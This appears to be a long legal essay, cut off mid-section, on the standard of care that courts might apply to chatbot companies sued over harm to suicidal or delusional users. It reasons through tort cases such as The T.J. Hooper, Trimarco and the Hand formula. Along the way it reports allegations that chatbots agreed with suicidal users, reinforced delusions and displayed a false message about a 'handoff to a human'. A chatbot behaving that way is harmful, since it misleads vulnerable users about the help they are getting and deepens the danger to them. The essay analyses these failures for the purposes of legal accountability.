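By default, an American jury would compare the defendant with a careful company that builds and runs chatbots. Such a company would do most of its work for the trip planner months in advance, by testing the model on simulated conversations with suicidal users, building software to recognize their messages, and deciding how the chatbot should reply. On the night itself, the chatbot would respond kindly, give a crisis line number and refuse to provide anything dangerous. An employee might never read the message. By this measure, a hundred referrals count in OpenAI's favor, unless other things ChatGPT said undercut them.

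This comparison fits negligence law well because it concerns decisions that people at the company made, but it is vague. Few jurors know how software companies test their models, so they would probably rely heavily on evidence about OpenAI's competitors.

A company's special knowledge raises the standard of care it must meet. The Restatement of Torts, a summary of American law that judges often follow, treats a defendant's unusual skill or knowledge as one of the circumstances that jurors should consider. OpenAI can measure how often its safeguards fail, and in August 2025 it acknowledged that they could become less reliable in long conversations. Jurors should therefore ask what a careful company would have done once it knew that. A startup that had only licensed the model might have a better excuse, but ignorance would protect it only up to a point, because a company is also responsible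 for what it should have known.

### A licensed therapist

A therapist would ask the trip planner how often the thoughts came, whether they intended to act on them, and whether they had ever attempted suicide. The two would agree on a safety plan and a time to speak again. If the danger seemed immediate, the therapist might call the family or an ambulance. A therapist who had made the same referral a hundred times would also be expected to notice that it was not working. OpenAI's figure therefore looks much worse when the company is compared with a therapist. Courts judge therapists largely by the accepted practice of their profession, under the medical custom rule.

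A company faces a therapist's standard of care only if it claims a therapist's skill or undertakes a therapist's work, not merely because users treat its chatbot as a therapist. In *Phillips v William Whiteley*, an English case from 1938, a jeweler pierced a woman's ears and she developed an abscess. The judge compared him with a careful jeweler, because customers don't expect a surgeon's skill from a jeweler. By contrast, in *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), a New York chiropractor without a medical license treated a patient who became paralyzed. New York's highest court said that the missing license did not prove negligence, but that a man who offered such treatment had to meet the standards of those who provide it lawfully.

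*Brown* would help a plaintiff whose chatbot called itself a therapist. The company could not avoid comparison with a therapist by arguing that software cannot hold a license or that some states now forbid AI therapy. But Character Technologies would say that the user who wrote the Character, not the company, made the claim. That defense seems weak if the company knew that people were confiding in its "Therapist" Characters and kept recommending them.

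A company can sometimes lower the standard with a candid disclaimer, because an older version of the Restatement holds people to professional skill "unless" they represent that they have "greater or less" of it. A notice that a Character is fictional may not lower it if the Character then says it is licensed. Arnold & Porter's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (2026), written for defendants, suggests arguing that the risk was obvious where a system had disclaimed giving medical advice. The firm also concedes that failure-to-warn claims often depend on when and how often users saw a warning, so a sentence in the terms of service may not be enough.

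The position in English law is similar. According to an article in Counsel, a magazine for barristers, the scope of any duty over a chatbot will depend heavily on what its provider says it can do. A disclaimer of skill differs from a term that tries to exclude liability. Under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, a business cannot use such a term to avoid liability to a consumer for death or injury caused by its negligence.

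OpenAI has also relied on its terms in *Raine*. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, told Insurance Journal (2025) that the company was blaming Adam for breaking the terms "by engaging with ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act." A breach could reduce the damages if jurors thought the user was partly at fault. But it has little bearing on how careful OpenAI had to be if the company could foresee that teenagers would ignore the terms.

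Even a company that truthfully claims no medical skill has to learn about medical risks. In *Shakoor v Situ* (2000), a patient in England died after taking a Chinese herbal remedy for a skin condition. The judge found for the herbalist and did not hold him to a doctor's standard, but said that he had to find out whether orthodox medical journals had reported that the remedy was harmful. By analogy, the maker of a companion chatbot could not ignore psychiatric research on delusions just because it had never promised therapy.

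### A trained lay helper

Crisis-line volunteers typically learn to listen, ask directly about suicide and judge how immediate the danger is. They help callers think of ways to get through the night, and bring in a supervisor or the emergency services if that seems necessary. They do not diagnose or treat anyone. A chatbot that met this standard would stay in the conversation with the user planning a trip, instead of giving a hotline number and going back to discussing hotels, and it would have some way of reaching a person. Of the human comparisons, this is probably the closest to what a general-purpose assistant can reasonably attempt.

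Courts have said little about what makes a volunteer competent, partly because a 1997 federal law shields individual volunteers at nonprofits from most claims of ordinary negligence. But in *Cattley v St John Ambulance Brigade* (1988), an English judge asked what an ordinary trained first-aider would have done, without requiring a doctor's skill. A court could use crisis lines' training manuals to set a similar standard.

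The analogy would also bring in the organization behind the volunteer, including its supervisors, and matching that organization would be expensive. More than a million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide each week, according to *Framing Responsible Design of AI for Mental Well-Being* (Cooper, Guridi and colleagues, 2026). Speaking to each of them for 20 minutes a week would take more than 8,000 full-time staff. Most would not need a human immediately, so a careful company could reserve its staff for the most dangerous conversations, but it would then depend on software to identify those conversations.

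A company may invite this comparison through what its chatbot tells users. McGuireWoods (2025) describes one of the coordinated ChatGPT cases, brought by the parents of Zane Shamblin, who allege that ChatGPT displayed a message about a "handoff to a human" when it had not connected him to anyone. If they prove this, OpenAI could hardly argue that nobody expects a chatbot to provide human help.

### A user known to be vulnerable

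Whichever comparison a court chooses, the company has to take more care over a person it knows to be vulnerable. The classic authority is *Paris v Stepney Borough Council* (1951). Paris, a garage worker, had sight in only one eye, and his employer knew it. While he was hammering at a bolt, a chip of metal flew into his good eye and blinded him. The employer had not given him goggles, and argued that it did not usually give them to anyone doing that work. The House of Lords held, by three votes to two, that the employer should have considered how much more serious an eye injury would be for Paris than for his colleagues, even though he was no more likely to have one.

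The trip planner's message puts the company in a similar position. A cheerful reply agreeing that nobody at the office would miss them might be harmless to most users, but a careful company would try to prevent that reply to a user who has disclosed suicidal thoughts. American courts reach much the same result by treating a known vulnerability as one of the circumstances when they judge whether care was reasonable.

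OpenAI might reply that Paris's employer knew about his eye, whereas nobody at OpenAI had read the conversation. Courts usually attribute an employee's knowledge to the company, but they have not settled when to do the same with information that only software has processed. But if ChatGPT stores what a user discloses and uses it to personalize later replies, the company will struggle to explain why it could not also use it to protect the user.

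A company can also foresee that some users will be vulnerable before any of them says so. In *Haley v London Electricity Board* (1965), a blind man tripped over an obstacle that workmen had left to guard a trench. The obstacle would have warned a sighted pedestrian. The House of Lords held the board liable, noting that about one Londoner in 500 was blind. If a million of ChatGPT's claimed 700 million weekly users were suicidal, that would be about one in 700. The company would still only have to take reasonable precautions, but on these figures it could foresee suicidal users.

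### A reasonably designed product

The families' product claims shift attention from the company to ChatGPT itself. California's tests for a defective design come from *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), in which falling lumber injured the operator of a loading machine on sloping ground. The state's Supreme Court held that a plaintiff could prove a defect in either of two ways:

- Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way.
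- Under the risk-utility test, the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury. The manufacturer must then prove that the benefits of the design outweigh its risks. Jurors consider how likely and how serious the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost, and what drawbacks it would have had.

*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) reports that the Raines rely on the consumer-expectations test. The California Supreme Court has limited that test to products whose minimum safety ordinary users can judge from everyday experience. Most people would probably expect a chatbot not to encourage suicide. They are less likely to share an expectation about whether it should alert a relative, so a complaint that it failed to do so belongs under the risk-utility test.

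For the trip planner, the risk-utility test would require a design at least as good as the feasible alternatives, after counting their drawbacks. According to Arnold & Porter, plaintiffs propose refusing all requests related to self-harm and automatically ending conversations during a crisis. They also allege that companies had some safeguards and weakened them for business reasons. If proven, that would be strong evidence that a safer design was feasible. OpenAI would reply that abruptly ending a conversation might leave a suicidal user more alone. A hundred referrals would not settle the question for either side, because jurors would ask what another design would have done after the first few.

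National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) suggests that generative AI may not fit this analysis, because no programmer wrote a particular line of code that produced the harmful reply. It quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, on how little developers understand about why a model produces the words it does. This is a real difficulty, but it should not defeat most of these claims. A plaintiff can show that a separate program could have blocked a reply, or that an earlier version of ChatGPT rarely produced anything like it, without explaining why ChatGPT produced it.

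Under *Barker*, jurors judge the product and may use hindsight. In a negligent design claim, they judge what the manufacturer did with the knowledge it had or should have had, and the plaintiff bears the burden of proof throughout. The families would therefore usually prefer strict liability, while the company would rather argue about its conduct.

### Whether ChatGPT is a product or a service

In its filings in the coordinated cases, OpenAI calls ChatGPT "a software-based service," National Law Review reports. If Judge Schulman accepts that label, the strict liability claims will probably fail, and the rule that makes the manufacturer justify its design would then not apply. The negligence claims would remain. The label could also matter to OpenAI's partners, because strict liability can reach other businesses in the chain of distribution.

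Precedent is mixed on whether software is a product or a service. Courts have typically treated it as a service, and a California judge decided in *Jacobs v. Meta Platforms* (2023) that Facebook was closer to a service than a product. That year, a federal judge overseeing the social media cases refused to classify whole platforms and instead asked whether each challenged feature was like a product. In another California case, *Argast v. Uber Technologies Inc*, McLaughlin (2023) tentatively ruled that alleging the Uber app was a product was enough at the pleading stage. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* argues that California should extend product liability to platform features, much as it modernized consumer protection a century ago.

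Lawyers disagree about what *Garcia* decided. According to National Law Review, Conway's order held that Character.AI was a product for the purposes of Garcia's claims, while Arnold & Porter say the question remained open. Both readings are defensible for a ruling at the pleading stage.

Winning this argument could hurt OpenAI. Courts judge a service by how well the provider performed it, so jurors would want to know what kind of service ChatGPT provides to a suicidal user. One answer is software, but the families would say it is emotional support and call a therapist or the director of a crisis line as a witness.

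### Three proposals from legal scholars

In *The Reasonable Robot* (2020), Ryan Abbott proposes that courts ask whether a reasonable person would have acted as the machine did. This test would apply when the machine does a job that a human used to do and its maker has shown that it is generally safer than a person. It would replace strict liability, which Abbott thinks discourages companies from introducing machines that would reduce accidents. Once such machines are common, they would become the benchmark, and a human who did worse might be negligent.

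Abbott's proposal works best for a self-driving car, which clearly replaces a human driver. A chatbot may have replaced a therapist, a friend or nobody at all, so a court would still have to choose whom to compare it with. Chatbots also make mistakes that people rarely make. A volunteer may miss a warning sign, but is unlikely to spend months agreeing with a caller that his family is spying on him. A chatbot could respond better than the average volunteer in most conversations and still do this with a few users. Jurors could not tell from its average performance whether the company should have prevented those cases.

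Bryan Choi's *AI Malpractice* (2024) considers whether courts should treat the people who build AI models as professionals and judge them by their field's own customs. Choi thinks this approach suits work that is essential to society and on which experts reasonably disagree. He does not think AI work has become that essential, so he recommends strict liability for now. Later, courts could apply the professional standard where experts still disagree, and ordinary reasonable care where they have reached a consensus.

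The case for waiting has weakened as hundreds of millions of people have come to rely on chatbots. But the profession Choi means is AI modeling, and its customs include little guidance on how to speak to someone who is suicidal. A handful of companies, several of them defendants, would also set most of those customs.

In *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (2020), Andrew Selbst doubts that negligence law can address some of AI's mistakes. He writes mainly about people such as doctors who rely on an AI system's advice. Negligence law depends on a careful person being able to foresee an error and avoid it. These users may be unable to do either, so a patient could be harmed even if no one was careless. He also warns that a system may improve results on average while its errors fall on particular groups of people.

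Selbst's argument applies less directly to the chatbot cases, in which the user is usually the victim and the defendant is the company that trained the model. OpenAI can run thousands of test conversations, which a doctor using someone else's software cannot do. The families also do not have to show that OpenAI could have predicted a particular sentence, because foreseeing the general kind of harm is normally enough. Selbst's concern is more serious when a chatbot reinforces a delusion so strange that no tester would have thought of it.

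### The UK legal statement

English lawyers tried to answer some of these questions in *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a legal statement that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published in July 2026. The taskforce is an industry-led body supported by the Ministry of Justice. Lavy, Munden and colleagues drafted the statement in consultation with experts including Abbott. It is not binding, though courts have often cited the taskforce's earlier statements on digital assets.

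According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the drafters kept the traditional comparison of the defendant with a reasonable person in the same position or, for a professional, with a reasonable body of the profession. Courts will probably consult expert evidence and industry guidance, which the statement calls a "useful yardstick," Mandagere reports. The statement also accepts part of Selbst's concern by acknowledging that a claim may fail if a reasonable programmer would have found the system's failure difficult to predict. If a system learned from data, a court should look at what data the developers used and how they tested the results.

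These questions matter more in England because strict liability is largely unavailable there. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 generally covers AI only as part of a physical product, so it would cover a talking toy but probably not ChatGPT. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, has said it will review this.

Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong* notes that the statement exposes developers of narrow applications to more liability than developers of general-purpose models. OpenAI may not get this advantage over the maker of a therapy app, because the protection for general-purpose models is for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses, and the use of ChatGPT for emotional support is now foreseeable. OpenAI also runs the consumer application itself, rather than only supplying a model for others to adapt.

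### A standard that varies with marketing and use

Courts could raise the standard of care according to what a company claims about its product and how it knows people use it. A therapist's standard would be too strict for a general-purpose assistant, but an app that promises to treat depression should meet a higher standard than ordinary software. The existing rules on professional skill and known vulnerability already provide some support for this approach.

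Cooper and colleagues interviewed 24 experts about tools for mental well-being, and the experts tied a tool's responsibilities to the benefits it guaranteed. They likened a tool that promises specific relief to an over-the-counter drug, and one that promises only general well-being to a nutritional supplement. They also distinguished a primary care provider, who has to deliver an effective treatment, from a yoga instructor, who guarantees no health benefit. The study concerned responsible design, not legal liability, and the experts disagreed about whether a tool that promised very little could be responsible.

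That disagreement shows the weakness of a standard based only on marketing. A company could escape the standard by promising nothing, even while profiting from a chatbot that people confide in. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by counting any system that provides companionship as a companion, whatever its designer intended. As a legal test, that definition would be too broad, because one lonely user could make a homework helper count as a companion. A court could instead look for a pattern of such use that the company knew about or should have discovered.

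On this approach, every company would have to take the precautions of a careful software company. The maker of a therapy chatbot would also have to match a competent therapist in whatever it claimed to provide. A companion chatbot would have to meet something like the lay helper's standard from the start, because it invites people to confide in it. A general-purpose assistant would have to meet that standard only after a user disclosed a crisis, as when the person planning a trip sent the message about suicide.

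Companies would object that they cannot plan for a standard that changes mid-conversation, especially when their software may mistake a song lyric for a confession. Jurors could allow for reasonable mistakes of this kind. But the higher standard would have to apply whenever a careful company would have noticed the crisis. Otherwise, companies would be safest legally if they did not check for crises at all.

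## Why following industry custom is not a complete defence

A chatbot company that did what its competitors did will argue that it was careful enough. American and British courts admit evidence of industry custom, meaning what most businesses in a trade actually do, but they do not treat it as conclusive. Courts long applied a more generous rule to doctors. The rule for almost everyone else comes from cases about accidents on tugs, freight trains and roofs, and one in a bathtub.

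### *The T.J. Hooper*

A federal appeals court in New York decided the leading American case, *The T.J. Hooper*, in July 1932. The case-law database Go Syfert's page on the opinion, *The Tj Hooper, 60 F.2d 737 (2d Cir. 1932)*, counts 381 citations in 89 courts, 67 of them in the last 25 years.

In March 1928, two tugs, the *Hooper* and the *Montrose*, headed up the coast toward New York, each towing three coal barges. Around midnight on March 8, in fair weather, they passed the Delaware Breakwater, where they could have sheltered. The next morning the wind rose to a gale. Off the New Jersey coast, the last barge in each line began to leak, and both barges later sank with their coal. Their crews survived. The coal's owners sued the owner of the barges, which sued the tugs' owner.

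The case against the tugs depended on whether their masters should have stopped at the breakwater. The weather bureau at Arlington broadcast a forecast every morning and evening. That morning's forecast of increasing winds, together with a slightly falling barometer, persuaded the master of another tug to take shelter, and three more followed him. The evening forecast was worse, with winds becoming "fresh to strong." The master of the *Montrose* admitted that he would certainly have taken shelter if he had heard a forecast like it, but neither tug had a working radio. The masters owned the radios on board, and the company that owned the tugs neither supplied nor checked them.

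Judge Learned Hand noted in his opinion that a suitable radio cost little, worked reasonably well if maintained, and gave warnings a tug could not get any other way. A tug towing half a mile of heavy barges could not maneuver easily, so it needed those warnings more than most ships. But only one towing line supplied its tugs with radios, so the owner could say that the trade had not yet adopted them.

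Hand answered that common practice and reasonable care usually coincide, but that an entire trade "may have unduly lagged" in adopting new equipment. He wrote that courts must ultimately decide what care requires, and that some precautions are "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission." The court held the tugs liable, but their owner had to pay only half the loss of the barges, which had also been in poor condition.

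The famous passage went further than the case needed, because Hand also found "no custom at all" about radios. Some tugs had them and some did not. He reasoned that when some operators have thought a device necessary, a court can at least say that they were right "and the others too slack." A family suing over a chatbot may need only this narrower point. If one company had a working safeguard and the defendant did not, the family would not have to show that the whole industry was careless.

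### The brakeman on the ice

Hand relied partly on a railroad case from 1903. A brakeman named Behymer, three months into the job, had climbed onto freight cars to release their brakes. Everyone there knew that ice covered the roofs. The engine pulled the cars onto the main track and stopped suddenly. Behymer lost his balance, his trousers caught on a projecting nail, and he fell between the cars.

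In *Texas and Pacific Railway Company v. Behymer* (1903), the railroad wanted the trial judge to rule that its liability depended on whether the crew had handled the train in the usual way. The judge instead asked the jury whether the crew had used ordinary care, and the Supreme Court approved. Holmes wrote that "what usually is done may be evidence of what ought to be done," but that the test is reasonable prudence, whether or not people usually meet it.

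Holmes accepted that freight trains jerk and that nobody can ordinarily complain about it. But a crew could stop gently when necessary, and a jury could find that it was necessary when the crew knew a man was standing on ice. Similarly, if a chatbot company defends its treatment of a suicidal user by showing that every company handles ordinary conversations that way, the defence may not succeed, because a practice that suits ordinary conditions may not be careful enough when the company knows of a danger.

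### How each side uses custom

In July 1976, Vincent Trimarco was sliding open the glass bathtub door in his New York apartment when it shattered and cut him badly. He and his wife had assumed the door was safety glass, but it was ordinary glass, which looked the same. An expert testified that shatterproof materials had come into common use for bathroom enclosures by the early 1950s. The landlord's managing agent agreed that, since at least 1965, landlords installing new shower glass had customarily chosen plastic or safety glass. A jury awarded Trimarco $240,000, after a 40 percent reduction for his own carelessness. An intermediate court overturned the award, reasoning that the landlord had no duty to replace an old door without earlier notice of the danger.

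In *Trimarco v. Klein*, New York's highest court explained that custom carries weight because it reflects many people's experience (Fuchsberg, 1982). Custom also bears directly on whether a precaution is practical, and it gives other businesses a chance to learn the safe practice. The practice need not be universal, so long as it is well enough defined that the defendant either knew of it or was negligent not to. A landlord faced with evidence that others customarily use safety glass can hardly argue that it is unusual or unaffordable. A landlord who had followed the custom could have used it to show due care.

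Jurors still have to decide whether the custom itself is reasonable, because customs "run the gamut of merit like everything else." They may also find that a door was safe enough when the landlord installed it but stopped being so as safety glass became cheap and common. But Fuchsberg approved the trial judge's warning that one landlord's better practice does not establish a standard. Trimarco needed a second trial on liability because the first jury should not have heard about a safety-glass statute that did not cover existing doors.

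A family suing OpenAI would cite its competitors' practices, as Trimarco cited those of other landlords. If several companies had been running a particular check on crisis messages for a year, OpenAI could not easily call it impossible or ruinously expensive. But this would not prove OpenAI negligent, because those companies might have been overcautious or had different users, or OpenAI might have had an equally good safeguard. OpenAI would point to competitors that did not run the check, to suggest that the family was demanding something unusual and perhaps impractical. That would not settle the matter either, because all of them might have been failing to take a reasonable precaution.

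Under Section 13 of the Third Restatement of Torts, following a custom is evidence that a defendant was not negligent, and departing from one in a way that increases risk is evidence of negligence, but jurors may decide otherwise in either case. According to the Restatement's commentary, quoted in Open Casebook, compliance "confirms that the actor has behaved in an ordinary way," but ordinary behavior can be careless. New Mexico's model jury instruction, on NMOneSource, gives compliance with government standards the same limited weight. The state has a comparable instruction for strict liability, so a company there can also raise its compliance against a product claim.

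In *Ludman v. Davenport Assumption High School* (Wiggins, 2017), the Iowa Supreme Court applied section 13 in a defendant's favour. A foul ball had fractured the skull of a visiting high school baseball player who was standing in an opening at the front of the dugout, the players' sunken shelter. The player's expert cited a published standard that recommended fencing the whole front. The school wanted to show the jury that most of the nine other dugouts its architect knew in the same conference also had two openings at the front. The trial judge excluded this evidence, comparing the school to a driver who excuses speeding by pointing at other speeding cars. The Supreme Court rejected the comparison because no statute governed the dugout, and it ordered a new trial at which jurors could weigh the custom against the expert's evidence.

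Wiggins also described two limits on such evidence. First, the custom has to concern the same kind of activity, so the Iowa court had earlier refused to judge a private bridge by the design criteria for public highways. A court applying that limit might not let the maker of a companion chatbot rely on what the makers of homework helpers do. Second, a habit of taking no precautions does not count. In a 1952 case about spoiled molasses, a witness explained, "We dumped it where it was most convenient." The court thought this indicated negligence, however common it was.

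### The British workplace cases

British courts reached a similar position more slowly. In the 1909 Scottish case *Morton v William Dixon*, Lord Dunedin said that a worker complaining of a missing precaution had to show either that other employers commonly took it or that the need for it was so obvious that leaving it out was folly. Read strictly, this test makes custom close to a complete defence.

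In *Morris v West Hartlepool Steam Navigation* (1956), a seaman fell into the hold of a ship whose crew had left the hatch covers off, with no guard rail. The owners had evidence that ships at sea generally did without rails in such circumstances, but the House of Lords found them liable by three votes to two.

Three years later, in *Cavanagh v. Ulster Weaving Company, Ltd* (Lloyd's Law Reports, 1959), the Lords considered the case of a laborer in oversized rubber boots who had fallen from a roof ladder with no handrail. The employer's expert defended the arrangement, and nobody seriously challenged him. The jury found for the laborer, but the appeal court in Northern Ireland overturned its verdict. Viscount Simonds restored it, saying that the expert's evidence carried very great weight but that the appeal judges had been wrong to treat it as conclusive when the jury had other evidence to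 consider.

Simonds did not want to abandon Lord Dunedin's approach altogether. He thought an employer should still be able to rely, at least as a starting point, on a practice that others had used widely "without complaint." A chatbot company could have difficulty meeting that condition, because by the time of the later deaths it may have faced several lawsuits over the same practice.

### The Hand formula

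If custom does not settle how much care a company needed to take, jurors need some other way to decide. Hand proposed one in 1947, in another case about a barge. In January 1944, the *Anna C* was moored at a Manhattan pier with a cargo of flour. Two men from a tug adjusted the lines that held a row of barges there, but the row broke loose and a tanker's propeller made a hole in the *Anna C*. Two tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody knew it was leaking because the bargee, who looked after it, had been ashore for 21 hours.

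Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the injury if it did (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

The harbor was busy with wartime traffic and the January days were short, so people were likely to rush when handling the barges. Hand held that the *Anna C*'s owner should have had someone aboard during working hours in daylight, and the owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking. Hand, who invented the formula, left open whether a bargee also had to stay aboard at night, and suggested that custom might decide that question.

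*Tort Law as a Public Good* (Hemel, 2016) gives an example about radios on tugs, with its units read here as thousands of dollars. A tug, its barge and the cargo are worth $1 million. Without a radio, there is a 1 percent chance of losing them, so the expected loss is $10,000. A radio costs $7,000. If it cuts the chance of loss to 0.1 percent, the expected loss falls by $9,000, and an owner who leaves it out is negligent. If it cuts the chance only to 0.9 percent, the expected loss falls by $1,000, and the owner can reasonably do without it. The comparison uses the *reduction* in risk because some tugs with radios will still sink.

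The arithmetic is easy, but the figures would be hard to estimate in a chatbot case. To estimate P, the probability of harm, a court would need to know how many deaths or breakdowns a safeguard prevents among users, many of whom were already ill. To estimate L, the size of the loss, it would have to put a price on a life. B, the burden of the safeguard, would include the engineers' time and the harm to users who lose a conversation that was helping them. Each side would hire experts to produce these estimates, and a modest disagreement about P could reverse the result.

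Courts seldom attempt the calculation. Wright, in *Hand, Posner, and the Myth of the "Hand Formula"*, finds that Hand mentioned the test in only eleven opinions, all between 1938 and 1949, and argues that he never applied it. In Wright's view, judges decide negligence cases by standards of justice that take account of the parties' rights and relationships. The formula may still be a useful guide to what the lawyers will argue about. Hand had reasoned in a similar way about the tugs in 1932, without algebra or figures, when he compared the small cost of a radio with the great protection it gave.

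### Epstein's criticism and the case for trusting the market

Critics have attacked both the facts and the economics of *The T.J. Hooper*. *The Path to the T. J. Hooper* (Epstein 1992) is the best-known historical criticism. According to Hemel, Richard Epstein reviewed the case record, as William Landes and Richard Posner had a few years earlier, and all three concluded that Hand was wrong. At least 90 percent of tugs on the East Coast had radios. Epstein called the opinion "a populist manifesto for the tort law" and accused Hand of taking precedents out of context.

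If Hand's critics are right, the two tugs fell below the custom of their trade, and he could have ruled against them without criticizing anyone else. But he and his critics may have been counting different things. Hand knew that tugs carried radios, since both of these did, but he wrote that only one line supplied them, while the others left the matter to their crews. It may have been customary to carry a radio but not to make sure that it worked. The same problem could arise in a chatbot case if every company had some crisis safeguard but few checked that it still worked after three hundred messages.

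The economic objection is harder to answer. Landes and Posner wrote that if a safety device costs much less than it is worth to customers, it is "impossible to understand" why the trade has not adopted it. The owner could install the device, raise the price and make a profit. Posner, by then a federal judge, applied this reasoning in *Rodi Yachts v. National Marine* (1993). He accepted Hand's rule where a trade endangers strangers. But a business that endangers its own customers may lose them or have to charge them less, so he thought the market would set a standard of care that both sides preferred. Courts would then mainly check that each business met that standard.

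*Some Reflections on Custom in the IP Universe* (Epstein, 2008), an essay about copyright, similarly argues that a custom deserves respect if it arose from repeated voluntary dealings between the groups it governs, but should not bind strangers who systematically lose by it. The legal scholar Jason Solomon also favors deference, though he treats custom as evidence of a community's norms. He proposes that courts presumptively defer to custom, statutes and the market when deciding breach, so that less depends on jurors' own sense of what is reasonable.

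Even on Posner's and Epstein's view, custom should count for little in some of the cases against OpenAI. Suzanne Adams was not the ChatGPT user whose delusions preceded her death, and the people killed in the school shootings had no dealings with the company that could have influenced its practices. Many users are not customers in the ordinary sense either. OpenAI cannot offer users who pay nothing a lower price for accepting more risk. Some users are children, and the North Carolina girl allegedly harmed by Gemini was using a school-issued laptop.

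Paying adults may be no better protected, because customers can put market pressure on companies only over what they can see. A merchant shipping coal could ask whether the tug had a radio, but Trimarco could not tell what kind of glass he had by looking at it, and a chatbot user knows even less. Users may not see a crisis safeguard until they are in a crisis, and the company can change the model overnight. Users also don't negotiate the terms. Few people choose a chatbot for how it would treat them if they became suicidal, and someone who is already losing touch with reality may prefer one that agrees with him, so competition could reward weaker safeguards.

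Customers now learn about the worst failures from news reports and lawsuits, so companies have reason to fix failures that become public. They have less reason to fix those that stay in private conversations.

Hemel's reply holds even if customers are well informed. Suppose the tug owner thinks the $9,000 saving and the $1,000 saving are equally likely. The radio then saves $5,000 on average, so the owner does not buy it for $7,000. A $2,000 study would reveal the true figure, but paying for it would raise the owner's average total cost from $10,000 to $11,000. So no owner pays for the study, although three owners who split its cost would each save money on average. Each would rather wait for someone else to pay and then copy the answer.

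Hemel thinks lawsuits help to fill this gap because both sides have a financial reason to investigate. This benefit depends on a case reaching judgment, which the Character.AI settlements prevented. He also favors verdict forms with specific questions for jurors, which might have made the Los Angeles verdict against Meta and YouTube more useful to other companies.

His argument explains delay at a startup better than delay at OpenAI. A startup, like the owner of one tug, would get only a small share of the benefit of a study, while OpenAI, with hundreds of millions of users, would get much of it. The cost of a study would therefore be a poor excuse if OpenAI had not found out whether a safeguard worked.

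### Custom among AI developers

Legal writers were applying these rules to AI developers by 2024, mostly with large-scale disasters in mind. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, published in Lawfare that May by Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, noted that leading companies had begun to test their models for dangerous capabilities and to install safeguards against misuse. Such practices could inform a court's view of reasonable care, but the article said it would be unwise to rely entirely on the industry to regulate itself.

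*U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey), published by the research organization RAND in August 2024, warns that developers who do not use industry-leading safety practices may substantially increase their exposure to liability. It also suggests that people who want safer AI could develop new safety procedures, publicize them and get industry bodies to adopt them formally.

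"Industry-leading" is a higher bar than custom. Wiggins cites the scholar Kenneth Abraham, who reads the cases as assuming that a practice counts as a custom only if at least a majority of the trade follows it. One company's excellent safeguard would not meet that test, but it could still prove that the safeguard was feasible. In *The T.J. Hooper*, the example of a single towing company helped to show that the others were not careful enough. RAND's warning is therefore sensible advice, although courts have not made the best company's practice the legal minimum.

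Custom is less reliable here than it was for landlords because there are so few leading developers. No single landlord in New York could change what most landlords did. But if five companies ran most of the chatbots that people confide in, one company could turn a majority practice into a minority one by dropping a safeguard. The five could also end up with a low standard just by copying each other.

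Gabriel Weil argues for strict liability in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), because a plaintiff usually has to identify a precaution that a careful developer would have taken, and for the most extreme risks there may not yet be a known precaution that works. This is less of a problem in cases about distressed users, whose lawyers can already name several precautions, including better crisis detection and referral to a person.

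The UK legal statement of July 2026 keeps to the traditional rule by treating industry guidance as a yardstick, so an English judge could still find that guidance too lax.

RAND's suggestion about publicity matters because, under *Trimarco*, a defendant is held only to practices that it knew about or was negligent in not knowing about. If a company uses a safeguard but never discloses it, a family suing that company can use the safeguard to show what was possible. That evidence would be much less useful against a rival that had no way of knowing about the safeguard.

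## Why doctors were judged by their own customs

Doctors were long an exception to the rule that a trade cannot set its own standard of care. From around the end of the nineteenth century, American courts applied the medical custom rule, which held that a doctor who followed the profession's accepted practice was not negligent, even if a jury might have thought the practice careless. Many courts have since abandoned this rule. The reasons they adopted and then abandoned it matter here because AI companies would gain a great deal if courts extended it to them.

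### How the rule works

Under the medical rule, jurors decide less than they do under the ordinary rule from *The T.J. Hooper*, according to *The Role of the Jury in Modern Malpractice Law* (Peters, 2002). They decide what doctors customarily do and whether the defendant did it, while the profession decides how much safety is worth its cost. A court that applies the rule strictly may even exclude evidence that the customary treatment does not work.

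Jurors do not know medical custom from everyday life, so a patient who sues nearly always needs an expert witness, usually a doctor in the same field. New Jersey judges tell jurors to compare the defendant with "the average physician" and to learn the standard from the experts rather than guess (Healthcare Perspectives Blog, *A New Standard of Care for Medical Liability*, 2025). A patient can do without an expert only when anyone could recognize the mistake, such as an operation on the wrong leg.

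Courts used to narrow the comparison further, to doctors in the same town or a similar one, because a village doctor lacked the hospitals and colleagues available in a city. This locality rule protected some poor practice. It also made experts scarce, since few doctors would testify against a neighbor. In *Brune v. Belinkoff* (1968), an anesthesiologist in New Bedford, Massachusetts, gave a woman eight milligrams of a spinal anesthetic during childbirth, and she had weakness in one leg afterwards. Eight milligrams was the usual dose in New Bedford, but doctors in Boston, about 50 miles away, used five or less. The state's highest court abandoned the locality rule and told trial judges to treat local resources as just one circumstance in deciding what care was required. Most other states have also abandoned the strict version of the rule.

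A doctor may also follow a minority school of thought if it is a respectable one. This "respectable minority" defense is meant to keep judges and jurors from choosing between schools when doctors disagree. But Peters notes that courts usually let the jury decide whether the school was respectable, which is not very different from deciding whether the treatment was reasonable.

### *Bolam* and *Bolitho*

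The English version of the rule comes from a case about mental health care. In 1954, John Bolam received electroconvulsive therapy for depression at Friern Hospital in London. The staff gave him no relaxant drug and did little to restrain him, and the convulsions fractured his hips. Doctors disagreed about both precautions. The drug reduced the risk of fractures, but that risk was already low, at about one in 10,000, and the drug carried a small risk of death.

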